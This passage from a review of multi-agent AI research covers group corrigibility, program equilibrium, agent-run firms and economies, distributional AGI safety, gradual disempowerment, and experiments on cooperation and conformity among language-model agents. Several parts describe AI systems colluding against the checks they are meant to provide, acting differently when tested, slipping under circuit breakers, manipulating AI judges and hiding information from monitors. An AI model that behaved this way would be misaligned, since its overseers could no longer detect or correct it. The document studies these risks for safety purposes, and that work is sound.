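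When the joint profit is the sum of the separate profits, agents that are corrigible individually are also corrigible as a group, however many there are. Whatever the other agents do adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so its preference for waiting doesn't change. But small departures from a simple sum can break this result. If running both campaigns brought an extra 0.15, an agent with a mean belief of 0.4 would go over the 0.5 limit and stop waiting. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures under several other ways of combining profits, and conclude that group incorrigibility is the norm.

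That conclusion may be too strong in practice, because the failure also depends on what the agents believe. If the two agents expected 0.25 and −0.25 instead of 0.48 and −0.48, then by the same formula agent 2 would rather wait even after agent 1 had launched, so a joint launch would no longer be stable. How often real groups fail in this way depends on how strongly their members disagree, and nobody has measured that.

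The model also makes simplifying assumptions. It has two agents and one human overseer. The agents choose at the same moment without communicating, each knows what the other believes, and their beliefs don't change. The overseer knows the true value of every option. Communication might let the agents agree to wait, but it would also let them mislead each other. Agrawal and colleagues expect groups with several principals to be harder to keep corrigible.

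An earlier draft by Agrawal and colleagues includes a simpler example with two principals. Two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. If both wait for human approval, each country gets 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable, so the result depends on what each system expects the other to do. Fairly little trust is enough with these payoffs, since waiting is the better choice if a system thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will wait too. The numbers are invented, though, and a larger advantage for the first mover would raise that threshold.

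Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, modelled a related case in which two agents can always ask a person for supervision, and worked out what an agent facing an adversary must believe to remain corrigible. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the single-agent result can fail if the game is played more than once, if the person is not fully rational or if asking for feedback lowers the payoff.

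### Agents that can read each other's code

The models so far would apply equally well to people, because they leave out two features of software, exact copying and readable code. Game theorists have studied the effects of readable code since 2004, when Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium. In his set-up, each principal submits a program to play a game on its behalf, and each program reads the other's code before it chooses. The programs are in equilibrium if neither principal could do better by submitting a different one.

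This is enough to produce cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both principals submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. With the payoffs from the first section, each principal gets 3. A principal that switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

The same trick works for prices. If eight sellers all submit a program that charges 15 when the other seven programs are identical to it and 10 otherwise, the high price is stable in a single round. The sellers don't need to be patient, and a known last round makes no difference.

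Cooperating only with exact copies is fragile, since one extra space in the code would end the cooperation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that try to prove how the other will behave. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DUPOC.

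Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Roughly, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. DUPOC's code guarantees that a short enough proof of its cooperation would make it cooperate, so such a proof exists and both copies find it.

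The program CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same logic, two copies of CUPOD find that proof and defect against each other, although CUPOD seems the friendlier design. The limit on proof length can also change the outcome. With a limit of ten characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. A programmer who chose between the two designs by intuition could easily pick the wrong one.

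Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, established that when the two programs meet, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, at least in the proof system they use. They checked their results by computer but did not run the programs, because searching for proofs would take an impractical amount of computing.

A program can also simulate its opponent and copy what it does. Two programs that simulate each other could go on forever, so some designs have a small random chance of cooperating without simulating, which eventually ends the chain. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that with three players, each simulation starts nearly two new ones on average, so the number of simulations can grow out of control.

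### How commitment supports threats

Being able to commit also makes it easier to exploit others. Program equilibria can sustain any feasible outcome in which every player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1 for each player, so very uneven outcomes can be stable.

For example, principal A could submit a program that defects half the time against any program that always cooperates with it, and every time against any other program. If B accepts these terms, B gets 1.5 on average and A gets 4. If B refuses, B gets at most 1. So B is better off accepting, even though each would get 3 if both always cooperated. If both principals submit such a program, neither program always cooperates with the other, so both defect every time and each principal gets 1.

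People make threats like this too, but they often back down, because carrying out a threat usually hurts the person who made it. Ivaldi and colleagues note the same problem with price wars, which deter undercutting only if the other sellers would find it worthwhile to start one. A program that retaliates automatically won't back down, which makes both promises to cooperate and extortion threats more believable.

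Some of these effects can appear even when agents can't read each other's full code. Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments with eight simple programs, varying how much information each program had about its opponent and letting the more successful programs become more common. Cooperation mostly increased with the amount of information. When the programs could read each other's code completely, every simulated population ended up cooperating, although mutual defection would also have been stable. They treat this as a warning, because cooperation in their game stands for collusion between AI systems that are meant to check each other. They suggest that developers may need to limit how much information such systems have about one another. But the same information could help agents with different principals trust each other, so this limit might not suit agents that trade with each other. The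 results also depend on which programs the researchers included.

### What language-model agents do differently

Today's AI agents differ from these programs in ways that weaken both the hopeful and the worrying results. A language model's behaviour comes from its numerical weights, and nobody can prove from them how it will act in a given negotiation. An agent could show another its instructions, but the other would have no guarantee that they were real or that the model would follow them. Recognising an exact copy is also less useful than in the simple programs, because two agents with the same weights can behave differently if they have different instructions or have read different messages.

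Duclaux and colleagues prove that if an agent can change its behaviour without changing what others see, giving the players partial information about each other leaves the game with the same stable outcomes as if they knew nothing. Testing another company's agent before trading with it has this weakness, because the agent might behave well in every situation that resembles a test and differently in the real deal. The tests would deter cheating only if the agent couldn't tell the two apart.

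Agents can still make binding commitments with tools outside the model. A smart contract, for example, is a program on a blockchain that makes a payment automatically once certain conditions are met. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that such contracts can inspect each other, which brings them close to Tennenholtz's set-up. A contract can guarantee only what it controls, so it can ensure payment on delivery but not that an agent has described the goods honestly.

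The models of pricing and corrigibility also assume that agents have fixed preferences and choose whatever serves them best. A language model has no built-in discount factor, and its apparent patience may depend on the wording of its instructions. It also doesn't reliably choose the action with the highest expected payoff, so differences as small as those in the advertising example might not affect its choice. The thresholds are therefore more useful for identifying conditions that make a failure more likely than for predicting the exact point at which it will begin.

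Language-model agents may also cooperate when standard game theory predicts that they won't. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the July attack on Hugging Face, in which some OpenAI agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others. An agent that cared only about its own result would have had no reason to do that. If copies of a model commonly act this way, standard game theory could underestimate how easily agents collude, even when they interact only once or can't punish a defector.

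## Arguments about firms and economies run by agents

The models in the previous section involve a few agents and a narrow choice. Other researchers have considered whole companies, markets and societies run by agents. Nobody can test most of their arguments yet, because such systems don't exist at the scale the arguments assume, so the strength of the arguments depends on their premises.

### What agents do to the size of firms

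In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when anyone can buy work on a market. A bakery, for example, could hire whichever bookkeeper offered the best price each month. Coase answered that using a market has costs. The bakery has to find bookkeepers and learn their prices (search), agree on terms (bargaining) and make sure they do the work (enforcement). If these transaction costs exceed the cost of managing an employee, the bakery employs someone.

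Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that agents could do this kind of work at very low cost. An agent is under no time pressure, so it could start negotiating in January 2026 over a holiday rental for the summer of 2027 while handling many other negotiations. If buying on the market becomes cheaper, firms should buy more, make less themselves and shrink.

However, agents might also make it cheaper to run a firm, which would let firms grow larger. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) lists reasons why human firms stop growing. People communicate slowly, can't put everything they know into words, and need supervision because most of them would rather not work. Agents may not have these limits. The paper cites a model in which managing unrelated skills within one firm becomes cheaper while different markets come to need similar skills. Past a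 certain point, the model's economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that each operate in many industries.

The outcome depends on whether the cost of managing work inside a firm or the cost of arranging it outside falls further. Suppose an employee does a bakery's books for 1,000 a month plus 100 for management, while an outside specialist charges 900 but costs another 250 to find, bargain with and check.

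| | Employee | Outside specialist | Cheaper choice |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Today | 1,100 | 1,150 | Employee |
| Agents halve both kinds of overhead | 1,050 | 1,025 | Specialist |
| Agents cut management by 80% and transaction costs by 20% | 1,020 | 1,100 | Employee |

The specialist's lower price for the work itself also matters. If the bakery could rent an agent as good as the specialist, this price advantage would disappear and the bakery would have much less reason to buy from outside.

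Several papers from 2026 expect agents to favour markets over firms, but only for some kinds of work. *Going Headless?* (2026) considers companies that sell a complete AI service for one profession, such as law or accounting. Customers used to buy the whole bundle because connecting parts from several suppliers was expensive. Once agents can connect the parts cheaply, customers will pay a premium only for those that remain hard to assemble. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds that firms may keep work in-house where they have to meet governance requirements or where moving their records to another system would be expensive. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) identifies accountability as another limit, because an organisation may have to defend what it does with an AI system's output. For example, a law firm that uses an agent to find a cheap supplier of legal research still answers to its client.

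Agents also create transaction costs. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) defines the cost of passing a task's context from one agent to another as a weighted sum of six things: computing and delay, the handoff itself, detail lost in summaries, drift in meaning, checking, and governance. Adding an agent helps only if the gain from specialisation, parallel work or extra checking is larger than this sum. The formula is a useful list, but a firm would have to measure the weights before using it to decide how many agents to run.

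Transaction costs may fall less than the argument assumes. In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, agents can write tailored job application letters for almost nothing, so employers receive a flood of them and spend more on finding the right candidate. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. The internet largely failed to eliminate price differences between sellers, although many economists had expected it to. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a comment on their chapter, warns that large platforms could restrict which outside agents may communicate with theirs. Switching would then stay expensive, and the platforms would keep most of the gains.

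### A firm staffed by copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the case for larger firms much further in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines a company where AI systems fill every job, including management, and can do basically anything a person can. He is 25% sure that his account is roughly right.

His argument starts from the fact that software can be copied. A company that wants a million excellent human engineers has to find and train them, but if one excellent engineer is software, the company can copy it with all its skill and judgement. It can also copy a team whose members work well together. Because the cost of training is spread across all the copies, the company can afford to train the software far more deeply than a person.

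Copying also changes supervision. The head of Google can't read the work of 200,000 employees, so he relies on reports that others have filtered. An AI chief executive could run as many copies of itself as its computing power allowed, replace all 30,000 middle managers, and review every product plan and piece of code. A central model would absorb what each copy learned and make it available to all of them. Finally, an automated company could start a copy of itself in a new industry, which a company made of people can't do, and competition would favour the versions that did best.

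Patel then asks why such a firm would pay another firm's markup when it could copy the skill it needed. He still doesn't think a single giant firm is inevitable, because a company needs an outside measure of whether its internal plans succeed. In a market, profits and losses provide that measure, and a firm that grows too large may drift away from what its customers want. He also expects trouble between managers and shareholders, because the AI managers would know everything about the company while the owners would know as little as they do now.

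A more basic weakness is his claim that copies would have no conflicts of interest with the company, which is true only if the original wants what the company wants. Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI system to writing a contract. Neither can cover every situation, so developers can't be sure what an agent is pursuing. If a company copied a manager with a slightly wrong goal 30,000 times, every department would have the same fault, and no manager would be different enough to notice it.

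The merging step has the least support. Today's agents mostly pass text to each other, with the losses that *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* lists. Patel expects future models to exchange their internal representations directly, but in a footnote he considers that communication may be useful because it forces ideas to be compressed into discrete symbols. Direct exchange would also remove the messages that human supervisors read.

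Copying also gives no firm a lasting lead if its rivals can rent the same model. Patel answers that the advantage would shift to data and knowledge about a particular industry. Hadfield and Koh describe how such a lead might grow as agents produce data while they work and the firm uses it to improve them. Firms that use data for prediction run into diminishing returns, but Hadfield and Koh think agents may keep improving for longer. Trials of agent-run shops, which a later section covers, are too small to settle this.

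### Markets with a boundary

If many firms use agents, those agents will trade with each other. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, call such an economy a sandbox economy in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They ask whether somebody designed it and how permeable it is, meaning how much events inside it can affect the human economy and vice versa.

| | Permeable | Impermeable |
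| :- | :- | :- |
| **Emerges on its own** | Agents simply join the existing economy | People and agents happen to find it hard to pay each other |
| **Designed** | A market with controlled exchange with the outside | A sealed market for experiments |

"Virtual Agent Economies" argues that, unless something changes, markets of AI agents will probably emerge without being designed and will be permeable, meaning that their trades affect the wider economy. Project Deal, Anthropic's office marketplace, was a small example of a market that was permeable but designed. The agents bargained inside it, and real goods changed hands afterwards.

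Tomašev and colleagues worry most about the speed of permeable markets. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices fell by about $1 trillion within 15 minutes, and Hadfield and Koh think automated trading probably made it worse. Tomašev and colleagues fear that a similar crash among agents could spread to ordinary businesses before anyone could react. They also expect people with better agents to get better deals. If agents negotiate constantly over small things, those advantages could add up to much greater inequality.

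One proposal is to give agents a currency of their own. Suppose two agents want the same holiday flat for their users. One could give way in return for agent currency, then spend it on something its user cares about more. A separate currency would also partly protect people's savings from fast trading among agents, because losses would spread mainly through the exchange between agent currency and ordinary money.

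That protection depends on limiting the exchange. If agents could always swap their currency for dollars at a fixed rate, they would all try to do so during a panic, and whoever had promised the dollars would bear the loss. But if the limits were very tight, users would get little benefit from what their agents earned. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed market would be useless.

It is also unclear who would set the limits. Each company gains by connecting its agents to real customers, whatever its competitors do. A company that kept its agents inside the boundary would lose sales, and the agent market would still be connected to the real economy through other companies' agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem. A boundary therefore needs either an authority with power over all the participants or an agreement that they can enforce.

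### General intelligence as a patchwork

In December 2025, several of the same researchers applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do any task people can routinely perform. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general ability might first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Most safety methods instead assume that one developer will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release.

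Their example is a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse them, and an orchestrator assembles the result. The group can produce a report that no member could produce alone. With enough agents and kinds of skill, such a network might cover everything people can do. They expect cost to favour these networks, because the best model is too expensive for most jobs and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Shared standards that let agents find and call on each other make the networks easier to build.

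A network of agents could suddenly become much more capable without anyone noticing, because a better orchestrator could cause the change and there would be no new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks no member could solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working closely together.

The weak point is the claim that a network of weaker models would reach general ability before any single model. It rests partly on the uneven abilities of single models, most of which reportedly could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. That figure is now out of date. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. The faster single models improve,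 the less likely a network is to reach general ability first. The argument from cost still holds, because people would still build networks of cheap agents around an expensive general one.

The definition is also loose. Tomašev and colleagues would say that a network that hires people for narrow tasks still meets it in a weaker sense, as long as agents set the goals and coordinate the work. In practice, it could be hard to tell who sets the goals.

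Their remedy is a partly enclosed market with several kinds of protection.

| Part | What it does | Main difficulty |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Insulation | Sends data in and out through controlled gateways, with people approving important actions | Useful connections are also ways out, and requests may overwhelm the reviewers |
| Charges for harm | Makes agents pay for costs they impose, such as filling a shared database with duplicates | Someone has to estimate the harm |
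| Identity and records | Links each agent to a legal owner and keeps a log that nobody can alter | Law often doesn't hold owners liable for acts they could not foresee |
| Reputation and bonds | Excludes agents that break trust and takes a deposit from them | Somebody has to catch them |
| Circuit breakers | Slow or stop trading after sudden changes | Agents may learn to stay just below the limit |
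| AI judges | Check work before an automatic contract pays for it | Agents may manipulate the judge |
| Limits on capability | Separate risky functions and cut resources after a sudden jump in ability | Nobody knows which jumps are dangerous |

The size of the bond needed to deter cheating depends on how often cheating is caught. Suppose an agent can gain 1,000 by cheating and overseers catch one cheat in ten. If an agent that is caught loses the bond but keeps the gain, the bond must exceed 10,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. A bond that large would shut out small businesses, so a market with poor detection would either tolerate fraud or exclude honest traders. A bond also wouldn't deter an agent that doesn't mind losing money.

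Besides these market rules, agents would have to meet minimum safety standards, monitors would watch the whole market, and regulators and insurers would put pressure on owners. Tomašev and colleagues argue that imperfect layers like these can work together if they fail for largely unrelated reasons. If each of four layers independently missed one attack in ten, one in 10,000 would get past all of them. But if the agents, the monitors and the judges used related models, one trick might fool them all. If such a trick worked for just one attack in a hundred, the overall failure rate would be about a hundred times higher.

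Competition could weaken the layers too. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers pay more for certified agents. A market with strong central controls also gives a lot of power to whoever runs them, or to any group of agents that takes them over.

Tomašev and colleagues think a network may be easier to govern than one very capable system, since people can observe messages and payments more easily than a model's internal reasoning. That advantage shrinks if agents can hide information in ordinary messages. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the measures they propose are not yet fully developed. A later section covers the market rules that researchers have tried.

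### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if no agent rebels and every market works.

The argument starts from the premise that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present. People steer institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Institutions also have to look after people because they need people's work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A café sells coffee that its customers want because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because somebody needs their labour.

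If AI systems did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want. Governments funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would depend less on their citizens and have less reason to represent them. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

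Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would replace human workers and decision-makers with AI. A company that insisted on human approval might lose to a faster competitor. AI systems are easy to copy, and employers don't have to pay them a minimum wage or make social contributions for them. People might also stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would leave fewer skilled workers and speed up the change.

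In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have less and less influence over what the economy does. In the worse one, they can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent either outcome, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

One reply is that people would still own the machines. Suppose total output quadruples while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%. Total wages fall by a third, from 0.6 to 0.4 of the original output, but income from capital rises from 0.4 to 3.6. A tax of about 6% on that income would replace all the lost wages. Mass poverty would therefore be a political failure, since there would be plenty to share. Kulveit and colleagues could accept this arithmetic, because they fear that people who are no longer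 needed will lose the power to pass such a tax and keep it in place.

States that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Some give their citizens little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on taxpayers, though oil states still need soldiers, officials and other workers, which a highly automated state might not.

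Another reply is that companies need customers, so an economy that impoverished its workers would destroy its own demand. But firms can also sell to other firms. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which machines can make both goods for people and copies of themselves. If some machines multiply faster than others and buyers can't reliably tell them apart, the faster ones take over until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI and human consumption falls to zero. The model is extreme and depends on buyers being unable to tell the machines apart, but it shows that human demand isn't an automatic safeguard.

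*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges an assumption these scenarios share, that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The challenge is reasonable, because a long process gives people time to notice and respond. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that the groups gaining from the change will also gain the means to block a response. Their argument would be stronger if they could say how quickly that happens compared with how quickly democracies react.

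The competitive pressure may also be weaker than claimed. Laws can require a human signature, and customers may want somebody to hold responsible, as *Redrawing the AI Map* stresses. Such laws work only where they apply to every competitor, and a person who signs thousands of decisions a day has little real control over them.

### One power or many services

An older disagreement is about whether a world with many powerful AI systems would last. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought such a world might give way to a "singleton", his term for a world order with one decision-maker at the top. A later breakthrough could give one system a decisive lead, or the powers could unite by treaty. Groups of copies with the same goals could also outcompete groups whose members had to bargain. The last possibility closely resembles the firm of copies that Patel described ten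 years later.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler expected very advanced AI abilities to come from many specialised services, each performing a limited task. Together, these services could do everything a superintelligent agent could, including research on better AI, without any single system having broad goals of its own. Tomašev and colleagues build on this picture but find it less reassuring, because services that can find and hire one another may act together in ways nobody intended.

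Current products support parts of both views. Companies sell many specialised systems, as Drexler expected. They also sell agents that take open-ended instructions, and Hadfield and Koh expect people to give agents more general ones, such as to make $1 million. The more customers want such agents, the less the market will look like a collection of limited services.

Whether power would concentrate depends partly on Coase's question of what firms do themselves and what they buy from others. If copies of one model can trust each other while outsiders need contracts, bonds and audits, a single owner has an advantage that grows with size. Identity checks, reputation systems and enforceable contracts would reduce that advantage by making it easier for strangers to deal with each other. These measures, meant to make agent markets safe, could therefore also help keep the economy divided among many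 owners. But that division alone would not protect people's influence, because competition between firms drives the process Kulveit and colleagues describe.

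## Experiments on cooperation, conformity and trust among agents

Much of the argument about agent economies depends on how agents treat one another. Theory does not settle this, so researchers study it in controlled experiments. Most of these experiments put copies of a single model in each group, which makes the results easier to interpret but harder to apply to a market.

### Sharing a fishery

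GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether agents can share a renewable resource such as a lake of fish. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes the rules. The lake holds up to 100 units. In each of up to 12 rounds, every agent privately chooses how much to take, and whatever is left then doubles, up to 100. If the stock falls below 5, it collapses. Five agents can take 10 each in every round, because the remaining 50 doubles to 100. If each takes 12 instead, the stock starts the second round at 80 and the third at 40, when the agents empty the lake. Each agent ends up with 32 units, compared with 120 from taking 10 in all 12 rounds.

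Only a small fraction of the models in the 2024 study sustained the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that the larger commercial models survived more often. Those models are now out of date. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews later experiments and finds that stronger reasoning does not reliably lead to cooperation, which suggests that poor reasoning was not the whole problem.

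In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (September 2026), a successor to GovSim, five agents choose how many fish to catch, discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can fine an agent for overfishing, move fish between agents or remove an agent from the group. In the hardest version, the fishery can't feed all five. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but then voted them down. This may not be a failure, since many principals would not want their agents to expel a colleague so readily.

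### Paying to prevent a disaster

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games in which players contribute towards a common target. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, or 20 per player, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

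Whether the target is worth reaching depends on p. If every player pays 20, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep 4 when p is 0.9 and 36 when p is 0.1. The two choices leave players with the same expected amount at p = 0.5, so a group that responded to the risk would pay nothing below that level and 20 each above it.

The researchers tested one model from each of five companies, choosing the kind a business might deploy in large numbers. Six copies of the same model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels, from no risk to certain disaster.

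| Model | Average payment when there is no risk | Games that reached the target | Average expected payoff (best possible: 25.5) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

All the models except Grok 4.20 paid about the same at every level of risk above zero. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Four of the five models also paid when there was no risk, which costs the player and helps nobody. Extreme caution could explain paying when the risk is low, but not when there is none. When the researchers asked separately which strategy earned more, three of the models mostly answered correctly, but they went on paying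 about the same amount.

Qwen3-235B failed because it usually paid 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, whether or not the group still needed its payment. Grok 4.20 kept paying after the target was secured. Counting only successes would make Grok 4.20 look as cooperative as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, although Grok 4.20's players ended up with a quarter as much.

When the instructions told the agents that only their own final cash payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nearly stopped paying at zero risk. The researchers conclude that what looks like cooperation may be a habit of paying an equal share. Such a habit helps when an equal share is the right amount, but it gives little assurance about how the agents would behave in other situations.

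### Rules that make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told each agent to maximise its own points in four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without, and ran every possible combination of models three times. When the agents met only once, the newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

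The researchers then added rules that could make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. The table shows the average payoff on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates).

| Rule | How it works | Payoff |
| :- | :- | :- |
| None | Agents play once | 7% |
| Repetition | The same agents meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time | 59% |
| Simple reputation | Partners change, and each agent sees its new partner's recent record | 32% |
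| Extended reputation | Agents also see the records of their partner's earlier partners | 23% |
| Mediator | Agents can hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public | 70% |
| Contract | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, extended reputation, mediation and contracts can all support full cooperation among rational players, so the wide gaps between these mechanisms' results come from how the models use them. Giving agents more information about their partners' histories made cooperation slightly worse. Contracts did best, even though the agents had to propose the terms and vote on them. But the software enforced every contract perfectly, which is harder in a real market.

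In a simulation where users switched to the models that earned the most, cooperation rose to between 90% and 100% under repetition, mediation and contracts, because defectors earned less and users dropped them. Without any rules, the same switching drove out the more cooperative agents.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis, Zhao and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write and code 9,216 strategies for three dilemmas, one of them involving a shared resource. The instructions called for either a selfish or a public-spirited strategy. The researchers then simulated 512 users, playing in groups of 4 or 64, who copied the more successful choices of model and instruction. The groups of 64 settled on mostly selfish strategies and low payoffs. Players saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not reward or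 punish a particular agent.

Agents can fail to cooperate even when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a group where each needed information that others held. Agents could send it without penalty, and every agent was instructed to maximise the group's revenue. The study tested eight models, with five runs of 20 rounds for each. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as perfect players would have. Groups of OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50%, but groups of the more capable o3 reached only 17%.

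A low score could mean that agents didn't ask for what they needed or that others didn't send it. The researchers separated these causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% of perfect play when software answered every request, but 15% when software made the requests and o3 decided whether to answer. Withholding was therefore the main problem, and a small payment for sharing reduced it in models of this kind. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the method would work with any model.

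### How groups settle on one choice

Agents that want to cooperate may still have to agree on something arbitrary, such as a name or a file format. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two agents from a larger group meet at random, and each picks one of two words. If the words match, both gain 100 points; otherwise both lose 50. Each agent remembers its last five meetings but never sees the whole group.

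The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate large groups with little computation. Running the models directly gave closely matching results. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on 11 pairs of words that tend to expose social bias, running each case 1,000 times in groups of 24.

Groups changed their members' preferences in three ways. Some amplified a preference that each agent already had. Others created a preference where single agents had none. A single GPT-4o agent was neutral between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 every time. Groups could also reverse a preference. A single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

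This can happen because agents remember past matches. An agent with no experience may favour neither word, yet be persuaded more strongly by a few matches on one than by the same number on the other. An agent may also start out favouring one word but be easier to win over to the other. In a small group, the first few random choices often decide the result. In a large group, the luck averages out, and a slight difference in how agents respond to matches on each word pushes every run the same way, much as a slight bias in a coin shows reliably only after many tosses.

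The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. So a test with ten agents could miss what a thousand would do. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what individuals prefer and what the group does. They don't claim that the groups acted against human values.

### How a majority can trap a group

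In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) put 50 copies of a model in a group and gave each copy one of two opposing opinions. At each step, one agent saw a list of all the others' opinions and chose which opinion to support, whereas an agent in the naming game learns about the group one partner at a time. The researchers did this for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from immigration policy to cats and dogs.

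Almost all of the results fitted one formula. Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 when everyone holds the second opinion to 1 when everyone holds the first. The chance that an agent picks the first is

P = ½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. The number β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards the first opinion.

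Suppose β is 2 and only 5 of the 50 agents (10%) hold the opinion that the model favours. If an agent that reconsiders has less than a 10% chance of choosing that opinion, support for it will tend to shrink further. If the chance stays above the opinion's current share as support grows, support will recover.

| Leaning h | Chance of choosing the favoured opinion when 25 of 50 hold it | Chance when 5 of 50 hold it | What happens to a group that starts with 5 |
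| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.2 | 69% | 8% | Stays stuck, with about 3 supporters |
| 0.3 | 77% | 12% | Nearly everyone returns to the favoured opinion |

When β is 2, a group can be trapped in the opinion its agents don't favour only if their leaning is below about 0.27. Agents just below that threshold choose their favoured opinion most of the time in a balanced group, but a large enough majority for the other opinion can still trap them. Stronger conformity raises the threshold, so more opinions can trap the group.

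Over 60% of the opinion pairs could trap groups of Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To check the formula, the researchers ran ten simulations for each of 20 pairs per model, starting with almost all agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly separated the groups that recovered from those that didn't.

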